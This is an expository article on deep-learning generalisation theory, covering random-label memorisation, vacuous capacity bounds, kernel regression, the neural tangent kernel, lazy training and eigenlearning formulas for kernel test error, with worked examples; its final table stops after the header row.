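# Why overparameterised neural networks generalise: the neural tangent kernel, task-model alignment and what they leave unexplained

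## The puzzle of generalisation, 2016–2018

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets these numbers so that the function's outputs match a collection of labelled examples. Generalisation is the network's success on examples it was not trained on. Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than they need to fit every training example exactly. Classical statistics suggested that such a flexible model would fit chance patterns in its training data and predict badly. Large networks predict well anyway, and theorists still disagree about why. One influential answer draws on kernel regression, an older method that bases each prediction on the input's similarity to the training examples. On this account, a very wide network behaves like kernel regression with a fixed measure of similarity, the neural tangent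 kernel, and generalises when the task suits that kernel.

Training error is the share of training examples that a model gets wrong, and test error is the share it gets wrong on new examples from the same source. The difference between them is the generalisation gap. When the labels are numbers rather than classes, both errors are instead the average squared difference between prediction and label.

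### One network, two sets of labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) studied the puzzle experimentally in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in a copy of CIFAR-10, a benchmark with 50,000 training images in ten classes, with a class drawn at random. They then trained standard networks on the original data and on the relabelled copy. The table gives the networks' accuracies, in per cent, without any explicit safeguard against overfitting. The last two rows are fully connected networks with three hidden layers and one hidden layer respectively.

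| Network | Parameters | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

All four networks reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels. The small Inception network, which has about 33 parameters per training image, also reached 100% on random labels. Its test accuracy after training on random labels was necessarily at chance, which is 10% for ten classes. Randomising the labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor and required no retuning. Networks also fitted images made of random pixels. On ImageNet, a much larger benchmark, a bigger Inception network memorised 95.2% of about 1.28 million random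 labels spread over 1,000 classes.

The usual safeguards against overfitting improve generalisation on real data, but most of the generalisation remains without them. These safeguards include weight decay, which penalises large parameters, and random cropping of the training images. With both on, the small Inception network reached 89.05% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, against 85.75% with both off. Accuracy fell further on ImageNet, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but random guessing there would score 0.1%.

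Memorisation does not require an elaborate architecture either. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n distinct inputs of dimension d. Their construction projects the inputs onto a line, so that each becomes a single number, and sorts them. Each hidden unit has a threshold just below one of these numbers and is active only for inputs above that threshold. The first input then activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so one can choose the output weights in order, each correcting the prediction for one more input.

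### Why capacity bounds become vacuous

Classical learning theory limits the generalisation gap through capacity, a measure of how many different labellings a class of functions can fit. A typical bound has the form

test error ≤ training error + constant × √(c/n),

where c is the capacity. One version, Rademacher complexity, is the average success of the best function in the class at matching random labels of +1 and −1. The random-label experiment comes close to measuring it directly, and the result is near its maximum of 1.

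Such a bound depends on the network and on n, not on the labels, so it must be the same for both Inception runs. The gap on random labels was about 90 percentage points, so the bound must be at least that large. For the true labels, it can therefore guarantee only that the test error is no more than about 90%, which is what guessing achieves. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, meaning that it is true but rules nothing out.

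Counting only the functions that training can reach does not rule out memorisation, because the same training procedure also reached the memorising solutions. It is better to let the bound depend on the solution found, for instance on the size of its weights. In lecture slides on the Institute for Advanced Study website, the theorist Mikhail Belkin therefore calls the random-label result suggestive but not enough on its own to invalidate such bounds.

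In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested that reply by training five-layer networks on MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, with training sets of different sizes n. Test error fell roughly as n to the power −0.43, but two leading weight-based bounds rose at least as fast as n to the power 0.68, because the weights moved further from their initial values as the data grew. These bounds therefore do not capture whatever makes the network improve with more data. The paper also constructs cases in which uniform convergence provably fails even when applied only to the classifiers that gradient descent returns, all of which have tiny test error. It leaves open whether uniform convergence could work for training with explicit penalties.

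*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) gives a simpler argument based on label noise. Suppose that even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of cases because the labels are unreliable. A model that fits every training label has zero training error and a test error of at least q. The gap between them is therefore at least q however much data the model is trained on, so no theorem can show the gap shrinking to zero. A useful guarantee for such a model must apply to the test error itself.

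### A bias that suits the task

Training data do not determine the labels of unseen inputs. For any rule that fits the examples, another fits them equally well and disagrees everywhere else, so a learner needs a preference among rules, called its inductive bias. No preference suits every task, because a learner that labels unseen inputs correctly on one task will label them wrongly on another with the same training labels. Overparameterised networks must therefore have biases that suit the tasks people give them, as Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020) conclude in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*. An explanation of generalisation has to identify the bias and show that it suits the task.

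Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, thinks that older theory already had the means to do this. His example is a polynomial of very high degree with a penalty that grows with the degree of each term. It can fit pure noise, but if the data lie on a straight line it returns the line, because the line is the cheapest exact fit. The matching theorem assigns each function h a weight P(h) before anyone sees the data. With probability at least 1 − p, for every h,

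test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/p)) / 2n].

The theorem's bound does not depend on capacity. For example, if a function that takes B bits to describe has weight 2^(−B), then with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the bound for a classifier that takes 10,000 bits is its training error plus about 0.26. A list of 50,000 random labels takes about 166,000 bits, and for it the added term exceeds 1. The theorem thus distinguishes the run on true labels from the run on random labels, which capacity bounds do not, provided that the network trained on true labels is compressible.

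The disagreement is about that proviso. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) states that the bound is small if the learner can fit the data with a function to which it assigned high prior probability. The theorem does not guarantee that real data meet this condition. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that calling the favoured functions "simple" does not help, because simplicity depends on the language of description. The family sin(αx) has one parameter but infinite capacity. Their objection seems right, so anyone using the kernel account has to specify which functions count as simple and then check whether the target is one of them.

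### Kernel regression and its modes

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs. It must equal an inner product of features. Each input has a list of numbers, possibly infinitely long, and the kernel multiplies the two inputs' lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), and the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/ℓ), are standard choices. In both, similarity decreases with distance at a rate set by ℓ.

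Kernel regression predicts the label of a new input x by

f(x) = K(x,X)(K(X,X) + δI)⁻¹y.

Here X stands for the n training inputs and y for their labels. K(x,X) is the row of similarities between x and the training inputs, K(X,X) is the n × n table of similarities among the training inputs themselves, and I is the identity matrix. The inverse turns the labels into weights, allowing for training inputs that resemble one another. The number δ ≥ 0, the ridge, sets how much exactness to give up for a simpler function. The same f minimises

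Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + δ‖f‖²,

where ‖f‖ is the RKHS norm, the kernel's own measure of complexity. (The letters stand for reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that belongs to the kernel.) As δ goes to zero the formula gives interpolation, an exact fit to every training label, noise included. Of all the functions in the space that interpolate, it returns the one with the smallest norm.

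Eigenfunctions, or modes, show what the norm measures. They are patterns φᵢ that the kernel merely rescales: if x′ follows the distribution of the data, the average of K(x, x′)φᵢ(x′) over x′ equals λᵢφᵢ(x), where the number λᵢ is the eigenvalue. The modes are independent in the sense that the product of any two averages to zero, and each has an average square of one. The kernel is then the sum of λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′), and a function with coefficients vᵢ, f = Σvᵢφᵢ, has

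‖f‖² = Σvᵢ²/λᵢ.

A component along a mode with a small eigenvalue is expensive.

Suppose inputs have two attributes, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely. The kernel has three modes: a with eigenvalue 0.8, b with 0.1, and the product ab with 0.1. The only training example is (+1, +1), with label 1. Its similarity to itself is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1, so with δ = 0 the formula gives f = 0.8a + 0.1b + 0.1ab.

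| Input (a, b) | Prediction | Target a | Target ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1), the training example | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| (+1, −1) | 0.6 | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, +1) | −0.8 | −1 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | −0.8 | −1 | 1 |

Both targets agree with the training label, and the learner and its capacity are the same for each. The mean squared error over the four inputs is 0.06 if the true function is a and 1.46 if it is ab, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting zero everywhere. Kernel regression returns a blend because, of all the functions that fit the training example, the blend has the smallest squared norm. Its squared norm is 1, compared with 1.25 for a and 10 for ab. A ridge of δ = 0.25 would divide every prediction by 1.25, so the prediction on the training example would be 0.8 instead of 1.

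However, the size of the norm alone predicts little about test error. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues interpolated the training data with a kernel on raw pixels and obtained a test error of 1.2% with a solution whose norm was about 220. When they applied a wavelet transform to the images first, the norm rose to 390 but the error halved. Changing the features changes the kernel, and therefore which functions have a large norm.

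### Kernel machines show the same puzzle

In *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018) made such observations systematically, interpolating six real datasets of images, speech and text with Gaussian and Laplacian kernels. On MNIST the interpolating solutions had test errors of 1.24% and 1.57%. Stopping training before the fit became exact brought little or no benefit on any of the six datasets.

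They then replaced 10% of MNIST's labels with random digits. This makes about 9% of the labels wrong, so no classifier can be expected to have a test error much below 9% on data corrupted this way. With 15,000 training examples, the interpolating Laplacian kernel had a test error of 11.41%. The nearest-neighbour rule, which also fits every label because it copies the label of the closest training example, had an error of 21.21%. Exact fitting is evidently compatible with good prediction but does not produce it, and how a method predicts between the training examples matters.

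The bounds fail here as well. For Gaussian kernels and noisy labels, Belkin and colleagues prove that any function that fits n examples in d dimensions with a fixed margin has a norm above A·exp(B·n^(1/d)), for positive constants A and B. Most available bounds grow with a power of the norm, so they diverge as n grows. In high dimensions the theorem is weak at realistic sample sizes: for MNIST's 784 pixels, increasing n from a thousand to a million raises n^(1/d) only from 1.009 to 1.018. The measurements are more persuasive. On an artificial dataset with two well-separated classes, 1% label noise raised the norm more than tenfold, while the classifiers stayed close to the best achievable error.

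The Laplacian kernel needed 4 passes through the data to fit MNIST's true labels and 7 to fit random ones, a small increase like that seen in neural networks. The smooth Gaussian kernel needed 20 passes for the true labels and 873 for the random ones. The two kernels had similar test errors, so the ease of fitting random labels cannot determine how well a model generalises. The paper suggests that generalisation depends instead on the structure of the kernel and on the smallest-norm solution. Gradient descent started from zero finds this solution without any penalty, because it only adds multiples of the functions K(xᵢ, ·), one for each training input, and exactly one combination of these fits all the labels.

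This made kernel machines attractive for studying the puzzle. They show it without depth or learned features, and their solution has an explicit formula that can be analysed. Belkin later told Communications of the ACM that they are "in a sense a simpler model".

The analogy had limits. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues got a test error of 46% from a Gaussian kernel on pixels, close to the 48% of their three-layer fully connected network but far from the 14% of Inception. Applying the kernel to the outputs of a convolutional network with random weights cut the error to 17%, still without a ridge penalty, which suggests that much of the difference lay in the choice of kernel. In early 2018 nobody knew how to derive the right kernel from a given network, and Belkin and colleagues wrote that they knew of no clear counterpart of the RKHS norm for deep networks. The neural tangent kernel, published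 later that year, provided both for very wide networks.

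## Very wide networks train like kernel regression, 2018–2019

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, used a neural network to define a kernel, which measures the similarity between pairs of inputs. They showed that gradient descent changes the network's outputs according to these similarities, and that the kernel stays fixed during training in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In that limit, training on squared error ends at the kernel regression solution, with a kernel that one can calculate from the architecture before training.

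### From gradients to a kernel

Let f(x; θ) be the network's output for the input x, where θ is the list of all its parameters. Near the initial parameters θ₀, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

The gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) lists how fast the output changes with each parameter. The right-hand side is linear in the parameters, though usually not in x. It is therefore a linear model whose features are the gradients, and its kernel is the inner product of those features:

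K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ)·∇f(x′; θ).

This is the neural tangent kernel, or NTK. Two inputs are similar if the same changes to the parameters raise the output on both.

Suppose training minimises the loss (1/2n)Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The parameters then move at the velocity

dθ/dt = −(1/n) Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)∇f(xᵢ).

By the chain rule, the output on any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x)·dθ/dt, so

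df(x)/dt = −(1/n) ΣK(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

If the output on a training example is too low, training raises the output on that example, and on every other input in proportion to that input's similarity to the example. The equation is exact at any width if K is computed from the current parameters. This K is called the empirical NTK. It changes as the parameters do, which makes the equation hard to solve.

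If K keeps its initial value, the solution is simple. Let r be the list of the n training errors f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, which obeys dr/dt = −(1/n)K(X,X)r. The matrix K(X,X)/n has n perpendicular eigenvectors uᵢ with eigenvalues λᵢ. These are the kernel's modes and eigenvalues when the training inputs themselves serve as the distribution of the data. Along each eigenvector, the error decays independently of the others:

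uᵢ·r(t) = exp(−λᵢt) uᵢ·r(0).

If no eigenvalue is zero, every training error vanishes in the end, whatever the labels are, and the network's output on a new input becomes

f(x) = K(x,X)K(X,X)⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − K(x,X)K(X,X)⁻¹f₀(X)].

The first term is the kernel regression prediction with ridge δ = 0. The bracketed term is what remains of the random initial function f₀ after training. It is zero on the training inputs, and in the infinite-width limit its average over random initialisations is zero.

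This explains two of the facts in the puzzle. Gradient descent does not get stuck, even though the loss is not convex in the parameters, because the loss is convex in the outputs, and with a fixed kernel the outputs follow a direct path to zero error. Wide networks can also memorise random labels, because the argument holds for any labels y. Jacot and colleagues prove that the infinite-width NTK has no zero eigenvalues for distinct inputs of length one, if the network has at least one hidden layer and its activation function is not a polynomial.

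The eigenvalues can differ greatly. For 512 MNIST digits, Jacot and colleagues found the three largest to be 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. Gradient flow would take about 22 units of time to divide an error along the first mode, which is nearly a constant function, by e (about 2.7), and about 930 to do the same along the second. Jacot and colleagues suggest that stopping early can help because it avoids fitting the modes with small eigenvalues, which are typically noisier.

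### Why the kernel stays fixed

A network with one hidden layer of m units shows why width matters:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣσ(wᵣ·x), where σ(z) = max(z, 0).

The function σ is called ReLU, and a unit is active on x if wᵣ·x is positive. Suppose each aᵣ is +1 or −1 at random, the entries of wᵣ start as standard normal numbers, inputs have length one, and only the wᵣ are trainable. At the start, the m terms have random signs and largely cancel, so their sum is of order √m, and the factor 1/√m brings the output to order one.

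Now let the network learn a single example x with label 1, starting from an output of zero. The gradient for an active unit is aᵣx/√m, so all active units move the same distance c, in the direction aᵣx. Each movement raises the output by c/√m, because aᵣ² = 1, so none of them cancel. About half the units are active, so the output rises by c√m/2 and reaches 1 when c = 2/√m.

| Width m | Distance each active wᵣ moves | Units that switch off | Change in output |
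|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 4% | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.4% | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.002 | 0.04% | 1 |

A unit's gradient changes only if the unit switches on or off, which happens only to the few units that start within a distance c of their threshold. The kernel therefore changes by order 1/√m, while the output changes by order one.

As m grows, the sum over units in the kernel becomes an average over the normal distribution. For the trainable first layer, the kernel is x·x′ times the probability that a random unit is active on both inputs. With u = x·x′, this gives

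K₁(x, x′) = u(π − arccos u)/2π.

If the output weights aᵣ are trainable too, their gradients add the average of σ(w·x)σ(w·x′), and the full NTK is

K(x, x′) = [2u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)]/2π.

It equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.47 for inputs 60° apart, 0.16 for inputs at right angles and 0 for opposite inputs.

With two training inputs 60° apart and only the first layer trainable, K₁ is 1/2 between each input and itself and 1/6 between the two inputs. The eigenvalues of K₁(X,X)/2 are then 1/3 and 1/6. Equal labels lie along the eigenvector for 1/3, and opposite labels lie along the eigenvector for 1/6. From an initial output of zero, the training error decays as exp(−t/3) if the labels are equal and as exp(−t/6) if they are opposite, so fitting opposite labels to these similar inputs takes twice as long.

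For deeper networks, Jacot and colleagues compute the kernel one layer at a time. Leaving out the bias terms, the step from layer ℓ to layer ℓ + 1 is

K⁽ℓ⁺¹⁾ = K⁽ℓ⁾ × (average of σ′(z)σ′(z′)) + (average of σ(z)σ(z′)).

Here σ′ is the derivative of σ, and z and z′ are the signals that a random unit receives from the two inputs. In the limit, these signals follow a joint normal distribution. The second term comes from training the newest layer, and the first from training the layers below it. The theorem covers layers that become infinitely wide one after another and assumes a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU.

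### How wide is wide enough?

Jacot and colleagues tested the theory on ReLU networks. On inputs from a circle, the kernel of a network with 500 units per layer grew visibly over 200 training steps, while the kernel of a network with 10,000 units per layer barely changed. On MNIST, they trained networks of three widths towards a target that differed from the initial output only along the kernel's second mode. With a fixed kernel, the output would move to this target in a straight line, and wider networks stayed closer to that line.

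In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved that when all hidden layers widen together, the outputs of the network and its linearisation differ, with high probability, by at most order 1/√m throughout training, where m is the width. The learning rate η must be below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the kernel's smallest and largest eigenvalues. Some limit of this kind is necessary because each step of gradient descent multiplies the error along mode i by 1 − ηλᵢ. If η is above 2/λᵢ, the error grows and the parameters leave the region where the linear approximation holds.

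In their measurements on 128 MNIST images, the kernel changed during training by an amount closer to 1/m than to the 1/√m the theorem allows. A finite network's initial kernel differs from the infinite-width kernel by order 1/√m, which is more than training changes it, so the network's own initial kernel predicted its training better than the infinite-width kernel did. The linear approximation also worked for a convolutional network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images.

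These experiments used small learning rates and very wide networks. At a given width, the gap between a network and its linearisation grew with the number of training examples, so larger datasets need wider networks. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, some outputs keep growing late in training, and a small early discrepancy can become large.

The proofs require far wider networks than these experiments used. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, study the one-hidden-layer network above with a trainable first layer. Each wᵣ moves by at most a constant times n/(μ√m), where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of K₁(X,X). Keeping this movement small therefore takes more units when there are more examples, or when some examples are nearly alike, which makes μ small. Their theorem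 on training speed requires a width that grows as n⁷. For the 10,000 images in their own experiments, n⁷ is 10²⁸, and their networks had 10,000 hidden units. The theorems prove that the limit exists, but the width at which it becomes accurate has to be measured.

### Lazy training

In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) argue that the kernel stays fixed less because of width than because of a choice of scale. They call training lazy when a model stays close to its linearisation throughout.

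A model with a single parameter can be lazy. Let f = α(w² − 1), with w starting at 1 so that the initial output is zero, and let the target be 3. The tangent kernel is the squared derivative, 4α²w². Training ends when w² = 1 + 3/α. If α = 1, w moves from 1 to 2 and the kernel quadruples. If α = 100, w moves only to about 1.015 and the kernel grows by 3%. With the larger α, a small change in w produces the whole change in output, and f is almost linear in w over that range.

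In general, training is lazy if

‖f₀ − y‖ × ‖∇²f‖ / ‖∇f‖² is much less than 1,

with all the quantities taken at the start of training. The second derivative ∇²f measures how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both derivatives by α, so if the initial output is zero the whole expression falls as 1/α. This works for any smooth model of any width. Larger initial weights can have the same effect in ReLU networks: without bias terms, doubling all the weights of a three-layer network multiplies its output by eight.

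Whether a very wide network trains lazily depends on the factor in front of the sum over hidden units. The expression above shrinks as 1/√m when that factor is 1/√m, but it need not shrink when the factor is 1/m, because each unit then has to move by order one to change the output by order one. Infinitely wide networks with the 1/m factor can therefore learn features, and later theories in which the kernel changes during training build on them.

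Chizat and colleagues doubt that lazy training is desirable. In one experiment, they trained networks to match the output of a network with three hidden units on 100-dimensional inputs. As width increased, networks with the 1/√m factor generalised poorly, while the test error of those with the 1/m factor stayed near zero. They also compared ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with lazy training, which they produced by setting α to 10⁷.

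| Widened network | Training accuracy, lazy | Test accuracy, lazy | Test accuracy, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 61.0% | 61.7% | 89.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 55.0% | 56.7% | 91.0% |

The gaps in test accuracy are large, but the lazy networks had not fitted their training data. The authors attribute this to very unequal eigenvalues, which leave some modes almost untrained. The image results therefore understate what the kernels could achieve with complete training, so the experiment with three hidden units is cleaner evidence against laziness. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) likewise write in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review for physicists, that networks in practice often operate far from the lazy limit.

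### What depth does to the kernel

The results so far hold for a fixed number of layers as the width grows. Hayou, Doucet and Rousseau (2019), in *Mean-field Behaviour of Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Neural Networks*, took the width to infinity and then increased the depth. They proved that the kernel, suitably rescaled, approaches one that gives every pair of distinct inputs of equal length the same similarity. In that limit, a new input is equally similar to every training example, so kernel regression makes the same prediction for all new inputs.

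How quickly this happens depends on the variance of the initial weights. If the variance is low (the ordered phase), any two inputs become indistinguishable as they pass through the layers. If it is high (the chaotic phase), every pair of inputs ends up with the same correlation. In both phases the kernel approaches its uninformative limit exponentially fast in L. On the border between them, called the edge of chaos, the distance to the limit shrinks only as log(L)/L. Hayou and colleagues compared kernel regression on 10,000 MNIST images with ordinary training of fully connected ReLU networks initialised on this border.

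| Layers | Test accuracy, infinite-width NTK | Test accuracy, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96.64% | 97.05% |
| 30 | 96.95% | 97.55% |
| 300 | about 10% (chance) | 98.14% |

They conclude that the NTK cannot explain the performance of deep networks. The 300-layer result supports this, but at 3 and 30 layers the kernel was within a percentage point of the network, on an easy benchmark.

In networks of finite width, depth also makes the kernel more random. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied this effect in ReLU networks at the edge of chaos. They measured randomness by the mean of K(x,x)² divided by the square of the mean of K(x,x), which equals 1 for a kernel that is not random. This ratio grows like exp(5L/m), up to constant factors, so if depth L and width m increase in proportion, the kernel remains random however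 large the network becomes. The kernel can also change substantially in a single training step, so such networks may learn features from the data even in a regime that others regard as lazy.

Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, replaced these estimates with exact limits for all three kinds of initialisation. Their formula for the chaotic phase puts the standard deviation of K(x,x) at about 19% of its mean when the depth is 1% of the width, 67% when the depth is 10% of the width, and more than seven times the mean when the two are equal. In the ordered phase, the randomness disappears in the limit and the first training step leaves K(x,x) unchanged, but depth quickly makes the infinite-width kernel uninformative. So no initialisation gives a fully connected network a kernel that is both stable and useful when its depth is comparable to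 its width. The theory is safest for networks that are much wider than they are deep.

One can correct the infinite-width kernel for narrower networks. In *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025) calculated the first correction and found that it matched the statistics of randomly initialised networks from a width of about 20.

### A first bound based on alignment

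Arora and colleagues used the fixed kernel to bound test error. Write H for the matrix K₁(X,X), and suppose that the initial weights are small enough for the initial output to be negligible. Gradient descent moves the weights by a combination of the training gradients, Σcᵢ∇f(xᵢ), and this combination fits the labels exactly when Hc = y. The squared distance that the weights travel is therefore cᵀHc = yᵀH⁻¹y. Networks whose weights lie within a distance B of their starting point have a Rademacher complexity of about B/√(2n). Since the training error is zero, the standard theorem bounds the test error by twice the complexity:

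test error ≤ √(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n) + smaller terms.

The quantity yᵀH⁻¹y is the squared RKHS norm of the interpolating function, Σvᵢ²/λᵢ, where vᵢ = uᵢ·y/√n is the labels' coefficient along mode i. So the bound is small if the labels lie mostly along modes with large eigenvalues. In the example of two inputs 60° apart, yᵀH⁻¹y is 3 for equal labels and 6 for opposite labels.

Unlike capacity bounds, this bound gives different values for true and random labels. If the labels are ±1 at random, yᵀH⁻¹y averages at least 2n, because the eigenvalues of H average 1/2. The main term is then about 2 or more, however much data there is. Arora and colleagues prove that yᵀH⁻¹y is at most 9 if the labels are instead a linear function β·x with β of length one. The main term is then at most √(18/n), which is about 0.04 for 10,000 examples. They prove similar results for even powers of β·x and for sums of such functions.

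They tested the idea on two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10. The true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors of H, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them. This explains why networks take longer to fit random labels, as Zhang and colleagues had observed. Labels they constructed to lie along the bottom eigenvector took the longest to fit. When they randomised a growing share of the labels, the bound's main term and the test error rose together.

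The bound matched only the trend, however, and does not predict the error itself. It does not depend on the width m, so it cannot show whether a wider network would do better. Like the norm-based bounds that Belkin and colleagues examined, it also fails when labels are slightly noisy. Flipping 5% of ±1 labels at random adds at least 0.38n to yᵀH⁻¹y on average, which puts the bound's main term at about 0.87 or higher, above the 0.5 error rate of random guessing. Even without noise, the bound for a target of fixed norm falls only as 1/√n, whatever the true learning curve looks like. Predicting that curve required a formula for the average test error rather than an upper bound, and theorists derived one for kernel regression in 2020.

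## A formula for test error from task-model alignment, 2020–2021

In 2020, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan published a formula for the average test error of kernel regression, in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*. The formula uses the kernel's eigenvalues, the target's coefficient along each mode and the number of training examples. It applies to any kernel, including the infinite-width NTK. In a second paper, Canatar and colleagues added the effect of label noise and tested the formula on images.

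Much of the theory was about twenty years old and came from work on Gaussian processes, a form of kernel regression that treats the unknown function as a random draw from a distribution set by the kernel. *Learning curves for Gaussian process regression*, by Sollich and Halees, used the kernel's eigenvalues to approximate learning curves, which plot average test error against n. It also showed that eigenvalues alone can never determine these curves exactly. Sollich's 2001 paper *Gaussian Process Regression with Mismatched Models* considered targets that do not come from the kernel's own distribution, as is usual with real data. The learning curves then had plateaux and could have any number of peaks. The 2020 formula agrees with one of Sollich's approximations. The 2020 work added the connection to wide networks and evidence that the formula works on real datasets.

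### Learnability and the effective ridge

Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, found a simpler derivation and a simpler form. Each mode has a learnability

Lᵢ = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), where κ is the positive number for which ΣLᵢ + δ/κ = n.

The test error, averaged over random training sets of size n, is then

test error = E₀ × [Σ(1 − Lᵢ)²vᵢ² + σ²], where E₀ = n/(n − ΣLᵢ²).

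The learnability Lᵢ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of the target's component along mode i that the prediction recovers on average. It depends on how the mode's eigenvalue compares with κ, the effective ridge. Kernel regression recovers half of a component whose eigenvalue equals κ, nearly all of one whose eigenvalue is much larger, and almost nothing of one whose eigenvalue is much smaller. As n grows, κ falls, and kernel regression recovers more of the components with smaller eigenvalues.

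The sum in the square brackets is the error of the average prediction. Each mode contributes its power vᵢ² times the square of the share that the average prediction misses. σ² is the variance of the label noise. The test error includes the noise in the test labels, so subtracting σ² from it gives the error against the noise-free target. The factor E₀ is always above 1 and accounts for how much the prediction varies between training sets.

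If the labels are pure noise with variance 1, every vᵢ is zero and the test error is E₀. No kernel can then do better than predicting zero, as expected for random labels. For true labels, the formula gives a small error if the target's power lies in modes with learnability near 1.

### Why learnabilities sum to at most n

Suppose that the target is mode i itself, without noise. Write φᵢ(X) for the list of its values on the training inputs and K for the matrix K(X,X). The kernel regression formula gives the prediction a coefficient along mode i of

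λᵢφᵢ(X)ᵀ(K + δI)⁻¹φᵢ(X).

This is the learnability of mode i for one particular training set, and Lᵢ approximates its average over training sets. Because K is the sum of λᵢφᵢ(X)φᵢ(X)ᵀ over all modes, the learnabilities add up to

Tr[K(K + δI)⁻¹] = Σdⱼ/(dⱼ + δ).

Here Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the dⱼ are the n eigenvalues of K. If K is invertible, each of the n terms is 1 without a ridge, so the learnabilities sum to n. Adding a ridge makes each term less than 1 and the sum less than n.

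Simon and colleagues call this a conservation law and prove it for any complete set of independent functions, not only the kernel's own modes. The law is exact and holds for every training set. In the first worked example, where the kernel has modes a, b and ab, the three learnabilities with one training example are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which sum to 1. Simon and colleagues also tested the law by placing ten points on a circle, training on n of them, and using each of the kernel's ten modes in turn as the target. The ten learnabilities summed to n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide neural networks.

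The law makes precise the idea that no learner suits every task. The classic no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible targets, most of which look like noise, whereas this law averages over a single set of independent functions. For every kernel without a ridge, the learnabilities of the modes add up to the same total, n. Raising one mode's eigenvalue can only increase that mode's learnability and reduce the others'. A kernel is good for a task because its learnability is concentrated on the modes that the task uses.

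The rest of the formula does require an approximation. Separating mode i from the other modes in the kernel shows that its learnability is exactly λᵢ/(λᵢ + κᵢ), where κᵢ depends on the training inputs and the other modes but not on λᵢ. If the values of mode i on the training inputs behave like independent random numbers, 1/κᵢ is close to Tr[(K + δI)⁻¹] for every i, so a single κ can replace all the κᵢ. By the conservation law, the learnabilities sum to n − δTr[(K + δI)⁻¹], which becomes n − δ/κ. Solving Σᵢ λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ) = n − δ/κ then gives κ.

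The factor E₀ arises because the part of the target that the prediction misses has the same effect as noise in the training labels, and disturbs the coefficients of the modes that the kernel can learn. The variance of the coefficient along mode i is Lᵢ²/n times the test error. The test error therefore equals the bracketed term plus ΣLᵢ²/n times itself, and solving for it gives the bracketed term multiplied by E₀.

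The approximation is crude when there are very few examples and modes. With one training example and the kernel whose modes are a, b and ab, it gives an error of 0.25 for the target a and 1.27 for the target ab. The exact errors are 0.06 and 1.46.

### A worked example

Take a kernel with 10 modes of eigenvalue 1 and 1,000 modes of eigenvalue 0.001, and train on 20 examples without a ridge or label noise. The equation for κ is

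10/(1 + κ) + 1,000 × 0.001/(0.001 + κ) = 20,

and its solution is κ ≈ 0.091. Each of the top ten modes has a learnability of 0.916 and each of the thousand tail modes has 0.011. The top modes thus take 9.2 of the 20 units and the tail takes 10.8. The sum of squares ΣLᵢ² is 8.51, so E₀ = 20/11.49 = 1.74.

For a target with a total power of 1, the error is 1.74 × (1 − 0.916)² ≈ 0.012 if all the power is in the top modes, and 1.74 × (1 − 0.011)² ≈ 1.70 if it is all in the tail, which is worse than the error of 1 from predicting zero.

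| n | κ | Learnability, top | Learnability, tail | Error, target in top modes | Error, target in tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
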